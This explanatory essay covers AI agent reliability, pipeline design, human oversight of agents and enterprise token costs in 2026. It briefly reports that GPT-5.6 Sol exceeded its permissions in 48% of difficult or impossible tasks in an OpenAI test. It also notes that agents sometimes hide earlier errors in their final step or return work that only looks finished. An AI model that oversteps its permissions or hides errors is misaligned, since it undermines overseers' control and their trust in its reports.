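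In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, models tended to stop at their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check its own work would probably not have caught the problems. If a report has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each with a probability of 82%, it meets all ten only 14% of the time.

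AI developers' own records also show agents failing often. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by OpenAI's figures, its internal agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on its inference software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to check estimates, extrapolated from benchmark scores, of the longest tasks that models can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the extrapolated task length for the same models was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers for September imply internal figures of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

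An 80% horizon of 12 minutes, alongside success on nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, suggests that length has little to do with many of the failures. Some requests may have been vague or impossible from the start, an objection Naam also discusses. If a fifth of requests are impossible, no agent can get above 80% at any length. But employees at other firms would make equally messy requests, so the internal figures are probably a better guide than the benchmark to what a business would experience.

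A firm can tolerate failures if the agent indicates when it cannot answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the factual questions that a model does not answer correctly and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. Models with the same overall error rate can score very differently on this measure. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and answers 60% of the rest wrongly is wrong on 6% of all questions, and so is a model that answers 50% correctly and answers 12% of the rest wrongly.

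### How fast agents are improving

Forecasts based on current failure rates have quickly become outdated. In January 2026, the best model on METR's software tasks had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The working-week horizon reported in November is around the top of her original range.

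Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. They expect the same to happen with other tasks, one by one, as the output becomes good enough that nobody has to redo it. If the October and November results are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in under a month, while OpenAI's did not change.

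Long games are a fair test of whether an agent can avoid or recover from mistakes, since an early blunder can lose the whole run. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, a player makes hundreds of linked decisions. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

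Agents have also become better at using ordinary office software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. The announcement also covers a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed that test after an incident involving one of its models, so the company was already working to remove this failure. The result still suggests that developers can quickly reduce a particular kind of failure once they target it. Rabanser and colleagues suspect the same about calibration and rule-breaking, which improved while consistency lagged.

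Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts). OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and were succeeding more often at complex ones. People at the company still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

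METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. If it is right, we can estimate the delay between agents succeeding half the time and succeeding nearly every time. Under Ord's model the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, and on GPT-5's curve it is about eight. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would complete week-long software tasks 99% of the time between autumn 2028 and spring 2029, and day-long ones about eight months sooner. Naam gives a reason to doubt that this will carry over to everyday work, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict. Agents will therefore probably become dependable much earlier in work that a computer can check than in work that depends on context and judgement.

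## How do firms build dependable processes from an unreliable component?

Firms usually have a language model do only the reading and drafting, run the remaining steps on ordinary software, and send doubtful cases to a person. The whole process can be more reliable than the model alone, as long as the checks catch the model's mistakes.

In McKinsey's interview *Cost versus value*, David Tepper distinguishes pipelines from true agents. Tepper runs Pay-i, which sells software for measuring what AI costs and achieves. A pipeline, as he uses the term, is a fixed series of steps that uses a language model at one or more points. In a true agent, the model's output determines what happens next and when the process stops. Tepper says most vendors who advertise an agent are selling a pipeline, which is often what the customer needs. A pipeline is also easier to budget for, because the number of calls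 to the model is known in advance. He says a true agent's results can vary by a factor of 30 on the same prompt, and he gives the same figure for its token use.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a home insurer receives a claim for water damage, with a letter from the customer and a plumber's invoice for $1,840. A typical pipeline would handle it like this:

1. Ordinary code opens a case, finds the policy and confirms that it is active.
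2. A language model reads the letter and the invoice and fills in a form with the date, the cause, each item and the total.
3. Code checks the form against fixed rules.
4. If a rule fails or the model is unsure, code sends the claim to a claims handler.
5. Code prepares the payment, and a handler approves it if it exceeds a set amount.

Because code controls the order of the steps, the model cannot skip the policy check or pay the customer early. But the model can still misread the letter, and a fixed order works poorly for claims that nobody planned for.

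The rules catch errors that make the form inconsistent. If the model reads the total as $8,140, the items no longer add up to it. Rules can also catch a date outside the policy period or an invoice that the insurer has already paid. They miss errors that look plausible. Suppose the letter says the pipe had dripped for months, but the policy covers only sudden leaks. If the model enters "burst pipe" as the cause, the form passes every rule and the insurer pays a claim it does not owe.

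With a confidence threshold, the insurer sends a claim to a handler when the model's stated confidence is below, say, 90%. This helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The insurer can also check a random sample of the claims it settled automatically to find confident mistakes. If 2% of 1,000 automatic settlements a week are wrong, a weekly sample of 50 will contain about one of the 20 errors. Over a few months, the insurer can use these samples to estimate the error rate, but about 19 customers a week will still get the wrong answer.

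The insurer could also run the model three times on each claim and take a majority vote. Suppose the model decides correctly whether the policy covers the damage 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on 2.8% of claims instead of 10%. The vote is arguably more useful for finding doubtful claims. All three runs agree on 73% of claims, and the agreed answer is wrong on only 0.14% of those, so the insurer could settle them and send the other 27% to a handler. Real gains will be smaller, because voting doesn't help when the model misreads a letter the same way every time. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some kind of claim, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

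Automatic tests run the pipeline on old claims whose correct outcome is known. They are most useful after a change, since a newer model can break a process that worked with the old one. They don't catch errors on kinds of claims that are not in the test set. Building the set is harder in insurance than in programming, where a computer can check code by running it.

A second model can review the first one's work, but it needs to see more than the result because, Tepper argues, an agent's last step can cover up an earlier error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. The checks that would have reached most of the errors included an independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored and a fresh comparison of the agent's beliefs with the outside world. This is a judgement about past runs, and nobody tested whether the checks would have rescued those runs.

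Approval matters most for actions that the firm cannot undo. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. They also warn that a model may pay twice. Ordinary software avoids this by recognising a repeated request, but a model that retries a task writes a new request, which may not match the original. The insurer can avoid the problem by having code issue the payment with the claim number attached.

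### What firms had built by late 2025

The most detailed evidence on real agent designs comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover the 86 agents that were in use or in a pilot.

Of 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of their agent's steps in advance. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, with some freedom within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and that team used a sealed environment and strict tests before anything reached the live system.

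In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The most common way to check the agents' work was human evaluation (74%), followed by a second model acting as judge (52%). Every interviewed team that used such a judge also had people review some of the output. When asked about their top development priority, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance.

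The interviews support the argument that unreliability holds agents back, but not the argument that cost does. Teams generally chose the most capable models available and described running costs as negligible next to the wages of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. One team was an exception, with so much routine work that it trained an open model to run on its company's own chips. However, Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users, so they may have missed projects that were abandoned because they were too expensive to run.

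The percentages are less precise than they look. Respondents could skip questions, so the figure for steps comes from 60 answers and the figure for human evaluation from 31. According to the paper's summary, 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share that use it at all. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own contacts and events linked to UC Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The study had no comparison group of failed projects, so it cannot show that tight limits made these agents succeed.

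There is less evidence of how practice changed in 2026, and it comes mostly from companies with something to sell. Deutsche Telekom's *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide* (2026), published in September, advises firms to identify which processes suit a fixed sequence better than autonomy, and to build in human approval from the start. Tepper's remark about pipelines, made after the release of GPT-5.5, also suggests that fixed designs remained common. The ten-step limit is probably out of date, at least in software, because agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could in 2025.

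### How many cases a person must review

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision, because one model's stated confidence may be a better guide to which of its answers are wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this on 750 medical audit cases in *READY or Not*. In each case, an AI system read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated how confident it was. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

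If the process accepts a share *c* of the verdicts without review, its overall reliability is

$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,h$$

where *a* is the accuracy of the accepted verdicts and *h* is the accuracy of the human reviewers on the rest. No clinicians took part, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each of 16 systems, then tested it on the other half. A system passed if they could be 95% confident that the whole process got at least 76% of cases right.

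| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Chance of being more confident in a right verdict than in a wrong one | 68% | 60% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of verdicts accepted without review | 84% | 78% |
| Reliability of the whole process | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still passes | 68% | 81% |

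The fourth row follows from the formula and the other figures. The two systems would tie on an ordinary ranking, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work and still produced a slightly less reliable process.

Comparing systems at a single target can mislead, though. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate on the first half of the cases, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors, yet Qwen needed human review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen stated few different levels of confidence, which limited where the review threshold could be set, and the nearest setting that met the target was stricter than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and couldn't meet the target unless a person reviewed every case.

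A target of 76% accuracy is also low. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person, mostly because of the study's assumptions. Chatrath and colleagues added a five-point safety margin when they chose each threshold, so a target of 85% required 90% accuracy, the same as they had assumed for the reviewers. No system could match that on the cases it decided itself. Better reviewers or better models would reduce the share of cases sent to a person.

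### How well people catch errors

These designs depend on a person noticing what the software missed, and people are not very good at finding errors in work that looks finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment in which 36 people who knew Python each completed six small programming tasks with an AI agent while smart glasses tracked their gaze. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a silent defect, meaning an error that the check did not detect, in the last two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

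Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, since the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

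Careful checking took longer, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Gaze and heart rate did not reliably distinguish these outcomes, so an employer probably couldn't identify careful reviewers by monitoring either measure.

Reviewers may also become less careful as AI improves. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive, but it fits older findings that people monitor automation less closely when it rarely fails.

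The 39% figure will not apply to every workplace. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and the results ranged from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their results, so feedback may help. On the other hand, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and an insurer's handlers would probably see errors much less often and expect them less.

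If the same result held in the medical audits, and reviewers corrected only 39% of the wrong verdicts while leaving the right ones alone, they would be right on roughly 67% of the cases from Sonnet 5 and 78% of those from GPT-5.4. Both figures are around or below the minimum in the table. Clinicians who know that a case is doubtful would probably do better, but the 90% assumption needs testing.

Experienced professionals take shortcuts too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the three researchers also work. Developers who faced more code than they could read judged the agent's plan instead of its work, accepted code because it passed the tests, skimmed, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One gave the same prompt to two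 agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. These shortcuts are weakest against the errors that are hardest to see, because silent defects pass tests by definition and two models can make the same mistake.

The shortcuts are understandable because reviewing an agent's code can be slow. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that other people's code takes longer to read than their own, and that after each correction they have to review everything again in case the agent changed something else. Some still read every line when the code would become part of a larger system. Many made reviewing easier beforehand by forbidding certain actions, agreeing on a plan with the agent and giving it small tasks.

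An insurer's software could similarly show the handler the sentence about the dripping pipe next to the model's entry for the cause, instead of a completed form with a button to approve it. The insurer could also slip claims with known errors into the queue to measure how many errors the handlers catch and to remind them that errors occur.

### Giving the software more freedom

Many firms hope to reduce supervision as a system proves reliable. In *Bringing Agentic Power to Bear Across AT&T's Entire Business*, Markus (2025), chief data officer of the American telecoms company, announced a tool for building agents inside the company. According to Converge Digest, a telecoms news site, the first agents in regular use handled customer service update requests by moving data between systems. Every process had compulsory human checkpoints, a log of all actions and limits on what each agent could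 access. Markus later told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that some things happen autonomously but "the human on the loop still provides a check". A person "on the loop" watches a process run and can intervene, whereas a person "in the loop" has to approve a step before the process continues.

A firm can use an accuracy threshold to decide when to stop having people approve every output. The insurer could start by having handlers approve every claim and record how often they change the model's answer. Once they change its answer on fewer than 1% of simple water-damage claims, it could let those through without approval. But this measures only the errors that handlers notice. If they catch 39% of errors, a true error rate of 2.6% looks like 1%, and the insurer removes the human check too early. It would be safer to have a second handler decide a sample of claims without seeing the model's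 answer.

EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 both companies were using AI for more of their network operations alongside their engineers, and that AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, thought full autonomy was years away.

### How much work is left

Designs like these allow firms to use models that would be too unreliable on their own. Among the practitioners in Pan and colleagues' survey who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the job, 83% preferred the agent. Some interviewed teams said agents that took minutes to respond were still ten times faster than people. Many firms are already using agents, which is evidence against the view that they must wait for consistent models.

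The same designs limit how much work AI removes. If 30% of claims still go to a handler, the insurer saves at most 70% of the handling time, and probably less, because claims that are difficult for the model tend to be difficult for people too. If the claims sent to a handler take twice as long as the others, the saving falls to 54%, before counting the time spent on approvals and random checks.

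These methods also make each process slower to convert. Someone has to write down the steps and rules, connect the software to older systems and collect past cases with known answers. Some teams in regulated fields that Pan and colleagues studied spent months on the cases alone. Coding agents can shorten the programming, but they cannot easily establish what the right decision was on an old claim. The work also recurs. Chatrath and colleagues would retest the whole process after any significant change to the model, and Tepper says the leading models change every three to six months. He also says many companies he speaks to still use GPT-4.1 although GPT-5.5 is available.

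However, once an insurer has the pipeline and the test cases, it may only need to rerun the tests and set a new threshold to adopt a better model. The share of claims that reach a handler could then fall from 30% to 5% within weeks, even if the original conversion took a year.

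## Are inference costs rising, and for whom?

Token prices fell steeply in the second half of 2026, yet many firms were paying more for AI than they had a few months earlier. In October, Capelouto (2026), in *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn*, covered two consultancies' reports on whether organisations could sustain their AI spending. Three weeks later, Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, described falling prices as a problem for AI developers. Both articles can be right, because a firm's bill is the product of three numbers:

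$$\text{bill} = \text{number of tasks} \times \text{tokens per task} \times \text{price per token}$$

The cost per task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used per task, including retries. If the price per token halves, agents use twice as many tokens per task, and the firm gives them three times as many tasks, the cost per task stays the same but the bill triples. A manager who sees only the bill may well conclude that AI has become more expensive.

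### The price of a token

Providers quote separate prices for input (the tokens a model reads) and output (the tokens it writes). They also have a much lower price for cached input, which is text the model has already processed in the same session and rereads. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes between June and the end of September. In dollars per million tokens, they were:

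| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna (GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-6 in September) | $1 to $0.10 | $6 to $0.50 | $0.10 to $0.01 |
| OpenAI's Sol (GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-6.1 in September) | $5 to $2 | $30 to $10 | $0.50 to $0.10 |
| Anthropic's Opus (5 in July, 5.5 in September) | $5 to $4 | $25 to $20 | $0.50 to $0.20 |
| Anthropic's Fable (5 in June, 5.1 in September) | $10, no change | $50, no change | $1 to $0.25 |

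Most of the fall in GPT-5.6 Luna's prices came on 30 July, when OpenAI cut all three by 80%. Woolf found no sign that either company had lowered quality to cut prices.

Input and output prices did not fall for the most capable models, although Fable's cached input became 75% cheaper. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 for input, twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's input in June, and $50 for output. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz cited Fable 5, which also costs $50 for output, as a sign that AI prices were rising.

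Buyers who need a fixed level of ability rather than the newest model have done better. GPT-6.1 Sol came out 26 days after Astra at a fifth of its input and output prices, and Woolf considers the two comparable. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) likewise separates the price of a fixed level of capability, which falls steeply every year, from the cost of running the leading models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. A firm that already processes its invoices well with an older model benefits from that fall, while a firm that always wants the best model for its programmers gains less, mainly through cheaper cached input.

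The average price that customers pay per token depends on which models they choose as well as on list prices, and it seems to have risen in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing the Token Expenditure Index of Silicon Data, which tracks AI prices. But Phillips describes that index as a volume-weighted average price per million tokens. If so, the average price per token doubled, presumably because customers moved to more expensive models, and people who complained in the spring that AI was getting more expensive had a point. The index peaked at $2.07 in late May and fell below $1 in October, which would put it roughly back at its late-2025 level.

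Ramp, a payment company, tracks what its US business customers spend on AI. The average price they paid for OpenAI and Anthropic tokens peaked at $1.22 per million in late February and had dropped 48% by late October, according to Phillips. In the Ramp AI Index for November, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported a 21% fall in a single month.

### Where the November figures came from

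EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that token use rose 79% from October, the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%. These figures are consistent with each other, since 1.79 times 0.61 is about 1.09. But they are hard to use because the article does not name the index behind them and appeared on 26 November, before the month was over.

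The index is probably not Ramp's, because the same article puts October's spending growth at 40%, whereas Ramp's figure was 1.65%. The article singles out two Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which suggests the data came from a platform popular with developers, possibly OpenRouter, which gives them access to many companies' models through one account. Two days later, EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) presented OpenRouter's data as extending the earlier report. Those data show that token use rose 39% over the latest four weeks compared with the previous four, while spending was roughly flat. The direction is the same in both articles, but the 79% figure should carry little weight until somebody identifies its source.

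OpenRouter's list prices hardly moved in November, even though average prices fell. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the input and output prices of 374 paid models every day and found that 309 (83%) kept the same prices all month. There were 129 cuts and 123 rises. The average can still fall a long way if customers change what they buy. A firm that buys half its tokens at $2 per million and half at $0.20 pays $1.10 per million on average. If it then buys 80% at $0.20 and the other 20% at $2, its average falls to $0.56 without any price cut.

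Agents can lower the average price per token too. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that longer sessions contain more cached input, which is cheap. The average can therefore fall while each task becomes more expensive.

### Why agents use so many tokens

A language model does not remember the previous request. On every turn, the agent's software therefore sends it the whole session so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened, the results from its tools and its own earlier replies. If each turn adds *m* tokens, the model reads *m* tokens on the first turn, 2*m* on the second and so on. Over *n* turns it reads

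$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn and rereads the whole session each time reads 2.55 million tokens in 50 turns and 10.1 million in 100. Doubling the length of the session therefore roughly quadruples the number of tokens read. In the 50-turn session, only 100,000 of those tokens are new.

At Opus 5.5's input price of $4 per million tokens, the input for 50 turns would cost $10.20 without caching. With caching, the provider keeps the results of its calculations on the earlier text, so the model only has to process what is new, and rereading the earlier text costs $0.20 per million tokens. The 100,000 new tokens then cost $0.40 and the 2.45 million cached tokens cost $0.49, for a total of $0.89. Output adds another $0.50 if the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added on each turn.

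A 100-turn session costs $2.78 on the same basis, about three times as much as a 50-turn session. Its average price per token is 21% lower because more of the text comes from the cache. Ramp reported a monthly fall of the same size. The September price cuts probably contributed a lot to that fall too, but a firm could see the same drop just because its agents ran for longer.

The saving depends on finding the earlier text in the cache. Woolf puts the success rate at 90% to 100%, depending on the provider. If 10% of the rereading in the 50-turn session misses the cache and costs the full price, the total more than doubles, from $0.89 to $1.82.

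Woolf also estimates that cached reads make up 96% to 99% of coding agents' token costs, and concludes that Fable's 75% cut in the cached price made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. The 50-turn example suggests a smaller saving. Cached tokens are 96% of the tokens the agent reads, but only 55% of the cost of reading at Opus 5.5's prices. With Fable, the price cut lowered the session's reading cost from $3.45 to $1.61, a saving of 53%. Including output, whose price did not change, would make the percentage smaller. The saving gets closer to 75% as sessions get longer.

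Agents became cheaper by more than the drop in list prices for input and output. Opus's list prices fell by 20% between versions 5 and 5.5, but the cost of reading in the 50-turn session fell by 48%, from $1.73 to $0.89. On Sol, that cost fell by 74% between June and the end of September.

Longer sessions can use up these savings fairly quickly. At Opus 5.5's prices, the $1.73 that used to pay for 50 turns pays for about 75, so an agent that takes more than 50% more turns per task costs more than it did before the price cut. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Gartner, a research firm, expects AI firms to pay 90% less for inference on very advanced models by 2030 than in 2025. Gartner doesn't expect business customers to see the full benefit, because agents will need far more tokens per task and providers will keep part of the saving.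 So far, the price war of 2026 is evidence against the prediction that providers will keep part of the saving.

The number of turns does not have to rise, however, because a better model may take fewer wrong ones. In the computer-use test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as much time per task as its predecessor. The model with the lower price per token is also not always cheaper to use, because failed tasks may have to be rerun. If failures are obvious and the firm simply runs the task again, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. An $0.89 session that succeeds half the time costs $1.78 per success, and a $1.61 session that succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.79.

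### Uber's budget

The best-known complaint about rising costs comes from Uber. Angelo reports that the company used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging employees to use AI with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used it. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said it was hard to connect rising use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, was more positive. He said that autonomous agents wrote about 10% of the company's committed code and that the legal and marketing teams were using AI too.

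Uber spent a year's budget in four months, which is three times the planned rate. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post that this was unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anybody could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. If so, the overrun is mostly a failure to forecast how much employees would use the tools, and much weaker evidence about their price.

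Uber then limited each employee's spending on tokens to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limits apply only to coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. An engineer who uses two of these tools can therefore spend up to $36,000 a year, which Willison puts at about 11% of the median pay of Uber's US engineers.

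A cap of $1,500 a month is generous. With output included, the 50-turn session costs $1.39 at Opus 5.5's prices, so the cap covers about 1,080 such sessions a month, or roughly 50 every working day. At Opus 5's prices, it would have covered about 640 a month. An agent costing $300 a day, like those the podcast hosts described in February, would reach the cap in five days. But for most engineers, the cap probably works as a safeguard against runaway bills, and within four months price cuts had increased the amount of usage it covered.

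### From rewarding use to rationing it

Like Uber, other companies changed direction. Early in 2026, some companies treated token use as an achievement in itself, which people in the industry called "tokenmaxxing". *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) describes a leaderboard at Amazon that ranked employees by tokens used, and performance reviews at Meta that considered AI use. At one company, one employee spent more than $150,000 in a month. By June, Amazon and Meta had abandoned their leaderboards. Angelo mentions reports that Microsoft was cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences and moving its engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI.

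Ranking employees by the tokens they used was likely to produce waste. An employee could rank higher by keeping one long session open, because the tokens the model rereads count as use. Some of the spending that companies cut in the summer therefore probably never produced much, and the cuts to it are not evidence that useful AI work costs too much.

Firms now have several ways to control spending besides caps. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) describes businesses that set a cheaper model as the default for the whole company. The developers' own mid-range models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, gained most from this. A firm can also use routing, in which software sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If a router sends 80% of the 50-turn sessions to GPT-6 Luna and 20% to Opus 5.5, the average cost of reading falls from $0.89 to about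 $0.21. However, the router may misjudge a task and send it to the cheap model, which then fails or, worse, returns something that only looks finished.

A company's AI bill can rise even when neither prices nor its use has changed. Murphy (2026), in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t*, describes how Pylon, a maker of customer-support software, saw its annual Anthropic bill heading from about $400,000 to $1.4 million. This was because Pylon was about to pass 150 seats, when it would have to leave a plan that included usage and pay for its tokens separately. Pylon responded by setting spending limits and requiring employees to get approval to exceed them. Murphy, who runs the AI translation company Smartling, argues that firms should measure what they pay for a result, such as a resolved support case, instead of how much AI they use.

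More firms are likely to have this experience as vendors move to charging by use. TechInformed reports, from Ramp's data, that products that charge by use account for 36% of spending on AI features inside ordinary business software, up from 24% a year earlier. The median firm that pays by use spends about 11 times as much on such features as one that pays only by seat. Firms that use AI heavily are more likely to buy products that charge by use, so switching to one doesn't necessarily multiply a firm's bill by 11.

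### Most firms spend very little

Uber and Pylon are unusual. In Kharazian's figures for October, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% of firms was $10,200, or 625 times as much. An earlier reading, in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, gives a rough idea of the trend during 2026:

| Monthly AI spending per employee | Earlier reading | October 2026 | Change |
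|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,450 | $10,200 | +37% |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 | +31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | +43% |

Bills rose at every level. The median firm's bill rose by just under $5 a month per employee, but its total per employee is still less than many people pay for a single chatbot subscription. At the median rate, a firm with 100 employees pays about $19,600 a year. A bill of this size seems unlikely to keep a typical company from using AI more.

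The top figure calls for caution because it covers a small group of firms and varies a lot. It fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205, and Ramp had already revised July's figure from about $7,400 to $8,000 as more transactions came in. Many engineers are also on holiday in August. October's 9% rise could partly be similar noise.

Spending is concentrated in a few businesses. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in the data, and that most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. TechInformed reports median spending of $76 per employee a month at venture-backed firms and $7 at firms owned by private equity. Businesses with fewer than 25 employees spend $23, and those with 100 or more spend $3. Ramp's customers are also keener on technology than most firms. SemiAnalysis, a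 chip and AI research firm, puts spending at the median Fortune 500 company well below $100 per employee a year.

Most AI spending goes to programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks this kind of work suits cheaper and faster models. If that is right, AI could spread to many more departments without each running up bills as large as engineering's.

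A company with a low bill today might still be unable to afford heavier use. If the firm with 100 employees spent at the rate of the top 1%, it would pay more than $12 million a year. Few companies outside software would have reason to spend that much, but fear of an unpredictable bill can slow adoption even where the actual bill is tiny. A finance director who reads about Uber, for example, might reasonably hesitate before giving every employee an agent.

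The heaviest users are meanwhile learning to spend less. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that total token spending by Ramp's business customers was flat in August and September although they used more tokens. Kharazian records growth of only 1.65% in October. In Phillips's article, Kharazian says that the companies most committed to AI are slowing their spending fastest, and that "you can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done". This does not fit easily with October's rise in the top 1%, but one month of data is not enough to settle the question.

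### Could prices go back up?

Firms that redesign their work around cheap tokens are betting that tokens will stay cheap, but prices may rise. EconoTimes reports that in November, GPU rental prices outside the largest cloud companies rose by 4.4% for Nvidia's A100 chip, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the newer B200. Phillips concludes that AI companies charge customers less than AI costs to provide, and that the gap is widening.

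Higher chip rents don't necessarily raise the hardware cost of a token, which is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour. If the rent rises by 10.9% but a more efficient model produces twice as many tokens, the cost per token falls by 45%. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, it said the model needs less computing power to run than Opus 5 and is priced lower for that reason. Some of the price cuts therefore reflect real savings, although outsiders can't tell how much.

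Rising rents may also simply reflect strong demand. Tunguz quotes Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, who said in the summer that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027. If the shortage lasts, providers could raise prices or limit how much customers may use.

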